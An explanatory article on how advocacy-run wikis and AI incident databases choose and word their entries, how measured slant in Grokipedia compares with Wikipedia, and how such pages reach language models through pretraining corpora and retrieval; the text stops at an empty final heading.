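# How language models should weigh advocacy-run reference works as sources

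## What are advocacy-run reference works, and why do they record technology harms?

Campaigners who object to how companies use technology keep wikis, databases and maps of the cases that concern them. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from pages like these and cite them. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether the maker of a thermostat has ever removed features from units people had already bought. The manufacturer's site will probably describe any such change as the end of support for an older model, and a newspaper may have covered it briefly. The page that sets out the device, the date, the company's action and the evidence may well be an entry in the Consumer Rights Wiki, whose contributors document what they call anti-consumer practices and whose owner campaigns for changes in the law. This raises the questions of how far the chatbot should rely on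 that entry and how much it should tell the shopper about who wrote it.

An advocacy-run reference work is a wiki, database or tracker whose maintainers also campaign on the subject it covers. This definition applies regardless of the quality of the entries or the maintainers' politics. Even consumer advocates take opposing positions. In CCC's *Our Principles*, the Consumer Choice Center, a group with corporate partners, calls itself independent and commits to innovation and "lifestyle choice". If that group or a trade association kept a database of the damage done by regulation, it would be an advocacy-run reference work, just as a repair campaigner's wiki is.

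An advocacy-run reference work's goal, its accuracy and whether it selects facts from one side are separate matters, though people often confuse them. One example is the AI Resist List, a database of opposition to the AI industry that went online on 20 May 2026. Molnar, whose Refugee Law Lab supports the project, writes in *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (2026) that its premise is to challenge the idea that the industry's course is inevitable. That goal doesn't show whether the list is accurate, and Molnar reports that the team contacted every initiative but one before publication and reviewed the descriptions several times. The goal does affect which facts are included. The makers' statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *The AI Resist List*, calls the list "not meant to be comprehensive" and describes it as a sample of movements. Even if every line were true, a reader could not use the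 list to find out how many towns had welcomed a data center.

### Who keeps them

The AI Resist List is small. *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the launch announcement by the journalist Karen Hao, lists roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", which are projects building alternatives. The list's backers are Molnar's lab at York University, the Distributed AI Research Institute and a group called We and AI.

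The Consumer Rights Wiki is much larger, with 1,295 articles and 127 active contributors in May 2026. It belongs to the FULU Foundation, a nonprofit in Austin, Texas, founded by Louis Rossmann, who also runs a repair company. The foundation's stated mission is to inform consumers about "the erosion of ownership in technology" and to fight it on legislative, legal and cultural fronts. According to Rossmann Repair Group's *FULU Foundation USA*, the wiki began on the repair company's website, Rossmann moved it because "advocacy work belongs in a nonprofit", and neither body pays the other. The account names no donors. It does disclose that campaigners use the wiki's entries as evidence when state legislatures consider right-to-repair bills that would make it easier for owners and independent shops to fix products, so the wiki is useful to its owner for more than informing shoppers.

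Other campaigners have built maps and directories. Brockovich Data Center Reporting, a project of the environmental advocate Erin Brockovich, maps major AI data centers across the United States and the places from which residents have sent complaints. According to its notes, last updated on 11 November 2026, it is not a registry of every facility. Mozilla (2024) launched an AI Intersections Database that links AI's effects to human rights issues, and said it was meant to help organisations in "the collective fight" for technologies that help people.

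Several of the best-known catalogues of AI harm are incident databases, which record reported harms or failures and do not present themselves as advocacy. Editors usually build them from news reports and public submissions. Charlie Pownall founded one of them, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, in 2019. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it started as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public interest resource, independent of government and industry. beSpacific puts it at more than 1,000 entries, but that count is old and no recent one was at hand. According to an earlier description of the repository, one search filter was reserved for "Premium Members", which suggests that subscriptions have paid for some of the work.

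The AI Incident Database is the other large one. Its newest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828, though these identifiers are only a rough guide to the total. It is growing fast. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incident numbers between May and July. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the database with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute at the UL Research Institutes, and was looking for corporate sponsors in January 2026. The database depends heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom it credits with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93.

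Whether the database counts as advocacy is a matter of degree. The Partnership on AI, which helped to start it, calls itself "not a trade group or advocacy organization" in *Public Policy*. The founder, McGregor (2026), argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* for "blameless" reporting like that in aviation, where people report failures because the system exists to prevent the next one, not to punish. But McGregor also advises governments on what to collect and comments on a bill before Congress, which amounts to a campaign for better records. Such a campaign gives the editors much less reason to make any one company look bad than a right-to-repair campaign might, so "incident database" is the fairer label.

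Unlike an advocacy-run work, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has no product or company to campaign against, but it still needs checking. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, built it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The monitor showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Software draws the entries from news reports, and language models sort them. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD says that it does not independently verify the information and that there may be errors and omissions. It also asks readers not to report the contents as its official views.

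### Why they exist

Advocacy-run reference works record technology harms largely because companies seldom have to tell the public when their technology goes wrong. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026), Merken and Scarcella found no broad American requirement for AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. The existing duties apply only in narrow circumstances. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice to people whose personal data has leaked. Neither duty usually applies when a thermostat loses a function.

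New laws require AI developers to report incidents, but mostly to governments, so regulators may soon know much more than they did while people searching the web may not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. At the federal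 level, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported in October that the administration would require reports from AI companies. The order covers security incidents, and Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the White House statement specified no penalties.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet when the law doesn't require them to report. McGregor attributes this to liability, because an honest written account of what went wrong, and why, is what a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain. The firms that understand a failure best are therefore the most reluctant to write it down. McGregor thinks governments hold back for a related reason, since collecting data that could expose powerful companies to claims is politically harder than collecting data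 on security flaws. This is one experienced practitioner's judgment and not a measurement, but it fits the laws above, which start with security and the most serious cases.

Newspapers fill part of the gap, but then they move on to other stories. The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for only four days after it happens, because its designers wanted to catch the peak of coverage. Over longer periods, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention, some come and go, and some decline. These trends are in each theme's share of coverage, so a theme can decline while the harm continues. A standing record lets people find the old cases. In mid-November 2026, the AI Incident Database's latest reports included an indictment over a voice-cloning romance scam in Taiwan, which the news agency CNA had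 covered on 2 September.

Recording technology harms is dull work. People who want a law changed have a motive to do it that few others share, and that motive also shapes what goes into the record. An early mission statement of the Consumer Rights Wiki set a minimum goal of a searchable record, with factual citations, of the issues Rossmann had discussed on his channel over the years. The further hope was for a site where people could discover how the companies they buy from are "working against their interests".

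### How much of the public record they supply

Defenders of such works sometimes claim that there would be hardly any public record of technology harms without them, and there is some truth to this for AI. Wei and Heim name the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database as the most prominent private reporting systems, and all of them depend on submissions from the public. Academic work then builds on the same entries. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* charts the database's yearly totals. An incident that appears in all three places therefore still comes from a single record.

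But the claim needs two qualifications. First, it is mainly about databases that do not call themselves advocates, so we can infer little about campaign wikis from their importance. Second, these databases are mostly indexes of court filings, company notices, studies and news reports that normally existed before the entries did. Our World in Data warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts because it relies on media reports, and the OECD's monitor, which has about ten times as many items, also draws on the press. (The monitor's total is higher partly because it also counts hazards, including a forecast of job losses in Germany.) The databases' editors mainly contribute by finding, sorting and keeping existing sources.

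Official records are much fuller in older industries. American agencies collect reports of aviation accidents, adverse drug reactions and dangerous consumer products. Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. They cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. No catalogue of AI harms has comparable coverage. For leaked personal data, the notices that state laws require are a better starting point than any wiki. Brockovich's campaign map of data centers takes locations from the research group Epoch AI, an open dataset called Compute Atlas, news reports and public filings, and adds residents' complaints.

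An advocacy-run work may still be the best single page on a narrower set of subjects: features that a company withdrew after sale, local grievances, and small campaigns that no newspaper followed. The shopper's question about the thermostat concerns one of these subjects. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the record on them comes from campaigners.

### How an entry reaches an answer

The thermostat entry can influence a chatbot in two ways. One is through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers gather a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, and split it into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model can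 write fluently and reproduce many facts, but it doesn't store each page with its publisher's name attached. If the collection included the entry, copies of it and a news report on the same event, the model may later state the fact without any sign of which page it came from.

The other route is retrieval, which happens when the shopper asks a question. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the pages it finds and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. The model's weights don't change. Retrieval can pick up an entry that a contributor corrected that morning, and the answer can link to it, so the shopper can see where the information came from. The drawback is that a single page can have much more influence on the answer. One page is a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, but a retrieved page may be one of five, or the only one on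 the point, and its exact wording is in the model's input as it writes.

Framing is the choice of words, emphasis and context that suggests how someone should judge a fact. "The manufacturer ended support for its older thermostat" and "The manufacturer crippled thermostats that customers had paid for" might describe the same software update, and each might be defensible. Selection is a source's choice of which true facts to report. If the manufacturer had offered owners a refund and the entry did not mention it, a chatbot could remove the framing by rewriting the entry in a calmer tone, but the shopper would still not hear about the refund.

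## How do these works choose what to record, and how far can it be trusted?

The Consumer Rights Wiki has published the rules its editors follow when deciding what to include and how to word it. Most of them date from 2025, when the wiki was called Consumer Action Taskforce. *Wiki Content Policies*, from January of that year, adapts Wikipedia's three main content policies, which call for a neutral point of view, verifiable claims and no original research. It departs most from Wikipedia on neutrality, because the editors concluded that adopting that policy in full would conflict with the wiki's mission, which includes promoting "a consumer rights agenda" as well as documenting events accurately. They may have revised the policy since.

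### A campaigning voice and a neutral one

How neutral a page has to be depends on its type. Consumer Action Taskforce's *Article types* describes "theme" articles, which explain a general practice such as forced arbitration and why it harms people; articles on companies, products and individuals; and incident articles, which each cover one event or chain of events. In a theme article, contributors may state in the wiki's own voice that a practice is a major problem without citing anyone for that opinion, but they must still cite their facts and include counter-arguments. The neutrality rule applies in full to company and incident articles.

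Consumer Action Taskforce's *Editorial guidelines* compare the tone of theme articles to that of someone lobbying for change in a Senate hearing. Everywhere else, contributors may attribute malice to a company only if a court or regulator has established it, and they must name the body that did. So the incident page on the thermostat should give the shopper's chatbot an account of events, while the theme article on loss of ownership gives it an argument, even though both pages have the same publisher and layout.

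The wiki's neutrality rule leaves room for judgment. Like Wikipedia's, it discourages false balance, so contributors need not give equal space to a company's weak rebuttal when the evidence against the company is overwhelming. This is sensible, but a contributor has to decide that the rebuttal is weak, and contributors have usually joined because they already object to the kind of conduct in question.

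The wiki also accepts sources that Wikipedia would not, on the grounds that Wikipedia's preferred outlets often cover modern consumer issues poorly. Contributors may cite the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, which the policy describes as broadly correct despite occasional misleading claims. They may also accept an experienced repair technician's statement that a television has a design flaw, if the technician's peers have not challenged it. This is useful because technicians may well see a fault before any newspaper does, but it is a weak test because the peers may never have checked the claim. The editorial guidelines rank sources on four levels, with court decisions and regulators' findings at the top and forum posts at the bottom. Statements from consumer advocacy organisations are on the third level, "medium reliability", which would include statements from the wiki's own parent foundation.

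### What gets a company onto the wiki

Consumer Action Taskforce's *Moderator guidelines* allow a company to have a page only if it is connected to at least one qualifying incident. The incident must reveal a pattern or a policy and involve one of the newer kinds of exploitation, such as barriers to repair or the misuse of data. The guidelines allow good news only if the company did something actively positive, such as giving a mass refund for a failure that was not its fault and that it had no duty to put right. Reversing a bad policy does not count. A later version, Consumer Rights Wiki's *Moderator guidelines* as of March 2026, keeps all these conditions.

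The guidelines include worked examples of submissions. Moderators would reject a complaint that an Amazon driver twice entered a customer's garage without permission, because nothing suggests a company policy. They would also reject a complaint that Apple quoted $920 for a repair that a local shop did for $200, because it adds nothing to what the wiki already says about high repair costs. A submission about Motorola phones that lost significant functions without their owners' consent would qualify, and so, presumably, would one about the thermostat.

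These refusals probably improve the individual entries by keeping out grudges and one-off mishaps. But they also prevent the number of entries from tracking how often anything happens. Companies with clean records have no page, and once a serious incident has earned a company one, the hundredth customer with the same repair complaint doesn't add to it. The collection could therefore overstate how common some conduct is and understate other conduct, and a reader can't tell which from the entries.

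So a shopper can learn from an accurate entry that this manufacturer removed this feature, but couldn't learn even from the whole collection whether thermostat makers often do this or whether this one is worse than its rivals. The format tempts readers to draw those conclusions anyway, because a company page is supposed to give a rough appraisal of the company's attitude to consumer protection, followed by its largest controversies. In March 2026 the Consumer Rights Wiki also released a browser extension that flags the sites of companies and products with entries. A site may have no flag only because nobody has written the entry yet.

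New pages need extra care because the moderators admit an article if someone could reasonably find evidence for its claims, even if the contributor has not yet supplied it. The March 2026 version asks them to wait about 12 hours before putting most warning notices on a new page, so a chatbot that fetches the thermostat entry within hours of its creation might read unsourced text with no warning on it. That version also introduces a notice for articles whose contributors used AI without enough supervision. Consumer Action Taskforce's *General disclaimer* adds that the wiki has no uniform peer review, and that even a checked article may contain an inappropriate edit made just before a reader opens it.

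### How incident databases collect cases

Incident databases collect failures too. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (October 2026), Atherton and McGregor define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An editor must identify a specific event and an AI system, judge that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without that system, and find at least one source that supports the essentials. The editor does not have to establish that the allegation is true. According to an earlier AI Incident Database post on these definitions, the decision usually depends on whether someone alleges that an event meets the criteria.

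The editors put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in a title until a company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a finding. The word matters when a chatbot paraphrases the entry, because "the system allegedly rejected older applicants" can be accurate when "the system rejected older applicants" is false.

The database also leaves out most successes. Atherton and McGregor count it as a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually don't count it, because a built-in safeguard worked. This is reasonable in a database of failures, but like the Consumer Rights Wiki's narrow rule on good news, it leaves readers with examples of protection failing and no count of how often it worked.

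The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the collection as representative of "public incidents" and not of all known incidents. The first cases came from two people's lists of links. A research assistant took keywords from these, searched Google for them and opened the relevant results on the first three pages. The database has grown well beyond that collection, but it still depends on publicity. Atherton and McGregor expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harms inside private organisations. They warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven for driverless cars.

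Even the number of incidents depends on editorial choices. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database's more than 750 incidents for indexing problems. One difficult case was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record it as a single incident or as one for each family, and it isn't clear when the harm began or ended.

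AIAAIC similarly relies on public submissions and volunteer editors, but it also covers "controversies", so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. Paeth and colleagues say it indexes similar public reports using different methods. The two databases' totals are therefore not comparable, and when an event appears in both, the entries may well rely on the same newspaper story.

The OECD's monitor uses software in place of most editors. The OECD classed one recent entry as an incident because an AI system had processed personal data without proper consent, and it labels that explanation as AI-generated. A chatbot that cites the monitor when calling something an "AI incident" may therefore be repeating another language model's opinion.

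### Five faults to tell apart

A reference work can mislead through false facts, selective coverage, loaded wording, outdated entries or circular citation. These problems have different causes, although people often call them all bias, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

The simplest kind of error is a false fact. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an article on the journalist Bill Adair that gives him 19 years in minor league baseball. He never played, but the software had merged him with a baseball player of the same name. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found 32 errors in a second article that is actually about him. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have made up. Both articles had labels saying that Grok had fact-checked them.

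Careful publishers also make factual errors. In October 2025 Bose announced that it would end cloud support for its SoundTouch speakers. The magazine What Hi-Fi? reported that customers would get no compensation, then withdrew the claim in January 2026 in *Bose extends the life of its SoundTouch speakers following backlash*. Bose had offered a 25 per cent discount code, and owners could use its standard trade-in programme, but the company had mentioned neither when the magazine asked for comment. Any wiki entry that repeated the original claim would have been wrong despite citing a reputable source.

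Selection can skew a record even when every statement in it is true. Bose also partly reversed its plan, but the Consumer Rights Wiki's rules don't allow a reversal to count as a positive incident. The reversal can still appear on the page about the original decision, because incident pages are supposed to cover the company's reaction and whether the practice continues. Someone reading that page could therefore learn about it, but a count of positive and negative incidents would include only the negative one.

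Loaded wording is harder to demonstrate, since people disagree about which words are loaded. Wikipedia's biography of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, says that he signed a bill prohibiting abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia reports the same signing but opens the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) scores both sentences with a classifier, a program that here estimates the probability that a text's author supports conservatives. The estimate was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. The scores differ far more than the wording does, and many readers would call the difference in wording mild. But "pro-life" is the term DeWine's supporters prefer, and a chatbot that copied it would be adopting their vocabulary.

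An entry becomes stale when the facts change and nobody updates it. Grokipedia stopped updating in the spring of 2026 and resumed in late September, according to Adair. Volunteer wikis are also at risk. The Consumer Rights Wiki had about ten articles for every active contributor in May 2026, and an entry on the Bose announcement that nobody had edited since October 2025 would still describe a plan that Bose has changed. Staleness may be the most common fault in records of product changes, because people write entries while they are angry and corrections come later, with less attention, but this is a guess, as nobody seems to have counted.

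Circular citation occurs when a claim's support leads back to the claim. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) found 269 citations to Grokipedia itself in a sample of 1,000 Grokipedia articles collected in September 2026. They appeared in 29 articles, including those on Iran and Israel. An earlier sample of 69 articles, from November 2025, had none, but the samples differ in size, so this doesn't establish how fast self-citation grew. A milder problem occurs when works that look like separate sources share one. For example, MIT's tracker and Our World in Data's chart both draw on the AI Incident Database.

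### How little anyone has audited

Measuring how often these works are wrong would require drawing a random sample of entries and checking each statement against the filing, notice, study or report behind it. Nobody seems to have published such an audit of the Consumer Rights Wiki, AIAAIC or the AI Incident Database. Paeth and colleagues covered many incidents, but they studied how to classify them, they edit the database themselves, and they report no error rate. Adair checked two Grokipedia articles about one name. He is unusually well placed to spot errors in his own biography, and found none in Wikipedia's, but the sample is too small to give an error rate for either encyclopedia.

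Without audits, the best evidence about the Consumer Rights Wiki is its written rules, which show what its editors intend but not how well contributors comply. The rules call for citations, forbid invented quotations and give moderators several ways to mark poor work. There is also reason to doubt that the wiki would correct itself as Wikipedia does. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research that found less bias in Wikipedia articles that had been revised more often. Revision presumably reduces bias most when editors disagree with one another, but Consumer Action Taskforce expects contributors who share a desire to see consumers treated more fairly, according to its *Mission statement*. Such contributors may still correct each other's dates and prices, but they are less likely to notice that the company's side is missing.

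### Slant that researchers have measured

Grokipedia is the reference work whose slant researchers have measured most thoroughly. It differs from an activist wiki in important ways, since a language model writes it and it covers every subject, not only harms. But it has a political purpose, because Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to a Wikipedia he considered too liberal. Most of its topics also have a Wikipedia article to compare against.

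Koch and Posztos compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026 and of 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections. Their classifier read each sentence and estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. They averaged these over a biography and subtracted:

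lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's. In February, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies shifted to the right, by 0.126 on average. The mean shift was 0.001 for the 590 Democratic biographies and 0.002 for all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of them not of American politicians. The November results for the same politicians were almost identical.

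This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but the politicians' voting records suggest another explanation. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used a standard score of ideology based on roll-call votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The shift followed a straight line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

For a conservative with a score of 0.5, this gives a shift of about 0.18 to the right. The shift is almost zero for a liberal at −0.3 and about 0.07 to the left for one at −0.6. The shifts for moderate and strongly liberal Democrats therefore roughly cancel out in the average. A biography's lean rose about twice as steeply with the politician's ideology score on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

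They also tested whether Grokipedia favours the candidates Musk helped. The 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the test included so few candidates that it could have missed a small effect.

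These results don't conclusively show loaded wording. The classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician who does, and a longer account of a conservative's positions might raise the score without any unfair wording. Koch and Posztos acknowledge this, and point out that Wikipedia's own lean also rises with ideology. But the ratio was similar in the third of pairs where the two articles were closest in length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

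Wikipedia is also a baseline for comparison, not a neutral reference point. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which audits 1,394 article pairs, summarises two smaller studies. One, of 6 pairs, found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The other, of 395 pairs, found that Grokipedia's framing tended to vary with Wikipedia's, except on U.S. topics.

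For a model that reads such a work, how the slant varies by subject matters more than the average slant. A rule such as "Grokipedia leans right, so correct to the left" would help with conservative politicians but make matters worse for the most liberal ones. An activist wiki's slant might also vary by subject, and its articles might treat small repair shops more sympathetically than large manufacturers, for instance, but nobody has measured this.

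### The sources behind the text

A work's choice of sources is easier to measure than its tone. Mehdizadeh and colleagues matched 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. They first released the study in December 2025 and have since updated it with articles collected in September 2026.

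| Type of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Academic | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Encyclopedias and other reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Posts and other content from private individuals | 1.4% | 6.6% |

Grokipedia also has fewer citations for its length, with 21.8 per 1,000 words compared with Wikipedia's 34.0. Its share of nonprofit and think-tank sources is nearly three times Wikipedia's, and its share of corporate sources is also higher. In articles on science and technology, corporate sources make up 19% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 11% of Wikipedia's. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia may therefore be relying indirectly on material from campaigners or companies.

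None of this establishes that Grokipedia's claims are less accurate, because the researchers classified who published each source and did not check whether the source was right or supported the sentence that cited it. A nonprofit's report can be better than a journal article on the same point, and the Consumer Rights Wiki uses this argument to justify accepting a wider range of sources. Some of the categories are also hard to separate. A second model's labels matched the first's on 81.8% of a sample of 400 citations. Where the labels differed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time, and the researchers advise particular caution about the line between opinion and news. Classification errors could therefore explain the small gap in the opinion row, but the gap in academic sources is much too large for that.

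## How do they get into a model's training data?

A campaign wiki's entries can end up in training data without anyone choosing the wiki. Developers start with a huge general collection of web pages and use software to discard most of it, so an entry's chances of inclusion depend on who links to it, how it is written and how many copies exist. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish little about how they do this. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, and Dolma 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, are open collections with much fuller documentation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3, which the institute built for its Olmo 3 models.

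### From the crawl to the final mix

Both collections begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. Its crawler can't fetch everything, so it favours sites with a high rank in the network of links. The ranking uses a measure called harmonic centrality:

centrality of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 ÷ (fewest links needed to get from that site to this one)

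A newspaper that links to the wiki adds 1 to the wiki's score, and a blog that links only to the newspaper adds 1/2. Citations from reporters, forums and repair sites therefore help a campaign wiki get crawled. The crawler may fetch only a few pages of a new or obscure campaign wiki.

Site owners can also tell crawlers to stay away, which changes the mix of sources that rem ​ain. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) looked for state media in FineWeb. From late 2024, the number of English pages from editorially independent outlets such as the BBC fell several-fold, which the researchers attribute to publishers opting out. Pages from government-controlled outlets changed far less, and by mid-2025 these outlets supplied 93% of the English state-media pages. The finding is about state media, but campaigners also want readers and usually sell no subscriptions,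 so they too have less reason than a newspaper to block crawlers. A corpus could well contain a wiki's summary of a news report but not the report itself. Some small wikis do block crawlers, though, because the traffic strains their servers.

Whether a corpus includes a work also depends on timing. Dolma 3's web pages end on 31 December 2024, and the Consumer Rights Wiki's first content policies date from January 2025, so Dolma 3 can contain little or nothing of the wiki. FineWeb runs to mid-2025 and could have some early entries. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC are old enough to be in both. The thermostat entry could only appear in a later corpus. If that corpus's makers worked as Dolma 3's did, their next step would be to extract the text.

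A program strips out the page's code and keeps the readable words. This works well on wikis because their pages are mostly prose. But the link behind a footnote may disappear, so a reference to a court filing could become a bare number.

The pages then go through simple filters. Dolma 3's filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and pages that weren't in English. An entry with several paragraphs of ordinary English should pass. Filters are more likely to remove a one-line stub or an incident database page that consists mostly of names, dates and numbers.

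Dolma 3's makers removed duplicates in three rounds. The first deleted exact copies. The second grouped nearly identical pages, such as copies on two sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled page in each group. This affects openly licensed wikis because other sites may legally copy them. Copies give the crawler more chances to find the text, but they don't multiply its weight in the corpus. The surviving version may also come from a mirror site that copied the entry before a mistake was corrected, in which case the corpus keeps the mistake.

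The third round deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, but kept at least one copy of each. A wiki's standard warning that an article is badly sourced has the same wording wherever it appears. If the warning is long enough, this step would remove it from most of those pages and leave the doubtful claims in place.

FineWeb's makers remove duplicates only within each crawl, because they found that models trained on data deduplicated across all crawls did worse. A page that stays online can therefore appear many times. When Li and colleagues deduplicated their English articles by web address, the count fell from 79 million to 21 million, so each article had appeared nearly four times on average. A stable old wiki entry might be repeated in the same way.

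What developers call quality filtering doesn't measure accuracy. Dolma 3's makers trained a small classifier to tell good examples from bad ones. The good examples came from chatbot conversations, collections of instructions and answers, and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, while the bad examples were a sample of general web pages. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier version of the corpus, cautions that the term "quality filter" describes such filtering poorly. A calm, well-written entry about what a company did resembles the good examples whether or not it is accurate.

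The score then affects how often a page appears in training. The makers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and set a sampling rate for each of the 480 groups. In one example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic's text and repeat the top 5% seven times. To choose the topic proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would do best on a set of test questions. The chosen mixture had much more science, technology and software than the web does. An entry about a thermostat's software might therefore be sampled more often if the classifier files it under technology, but not under politics.

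| Dolma 3's web pages | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After the simple filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampled for the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Only about one document in 80 made it from the first row to the last. A well-written English entry has much better odds, because many of the discarded documents were copies, spam or text in other languages.

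Dolma 3's makers added Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which together make up 0.04% of the final mix, directly instead of relying on the general crawl. For pretraining, the makers wanted only sources big enough to affect a model at that scale, and they thought it better to save small but valuable ones for later stages. A campaign wiki is far too small to qualify, so it can get into pretraining only through the general crawl.

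### A tiny share of the whole, a large share of a subject

If each of the Consumer Rights Wiki's roughly 1,300 articles came to 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the whole wiki would be 1.3 million tokens. Dolma 3's final mix has 5.93 trillion:

1,300 × 1,000 ÷ 5,930,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000002

A single copy of the wiki makes up about one token in 4.6 million. Even if every article scored well enough to appear seven times, the wiki would supply only one token in 650,000. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 2.51 billion tokens, about 1,900 times as many as a single copy of the wiki.

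But a model's answer to a question about a thermostat depends on what the corpus contains about that thermostat. Suppose the wiki's entry has 1,000 tokens, two news reports have 600 each and the manufacturer's support page has 300. The entry makes up 1,000 of 2,500 tokens, or 40%. If both newspapers block crawlers, its share rises to 1,000 of 1,300, or 77%. These numbers are invented but plausible for a product that was in the news for a week.

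The best real evidence of this difference concerns state media in different languages. Li and colleagues matched page addresses in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, against 1,183 addresses of state outlets. They collected 118 million articles from 136 countries, or 58 million after removing repeated addresses. State media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages. State outlets supplied far more pages in Russian (about 7 million) than in Uyghur (about 30,000), but they made up only 1.0% of the Russian text because so much other Russian text exists.

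A large share isn't evidence of slant. State media also supplied 6.4% of the pages in Scottish Gaelic, all of them from editorially independent public broadcasters. The comparison between languages and products is limited, because a government newsroom can publish far more than a group of volunteers. But in both cases a publisher's share depends on how much everyone else has written, which may be almost nothing for an obscure product. It would take separate experiments to find out whether a large share changes a model's answers.

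### What a count of advocacy sites would take

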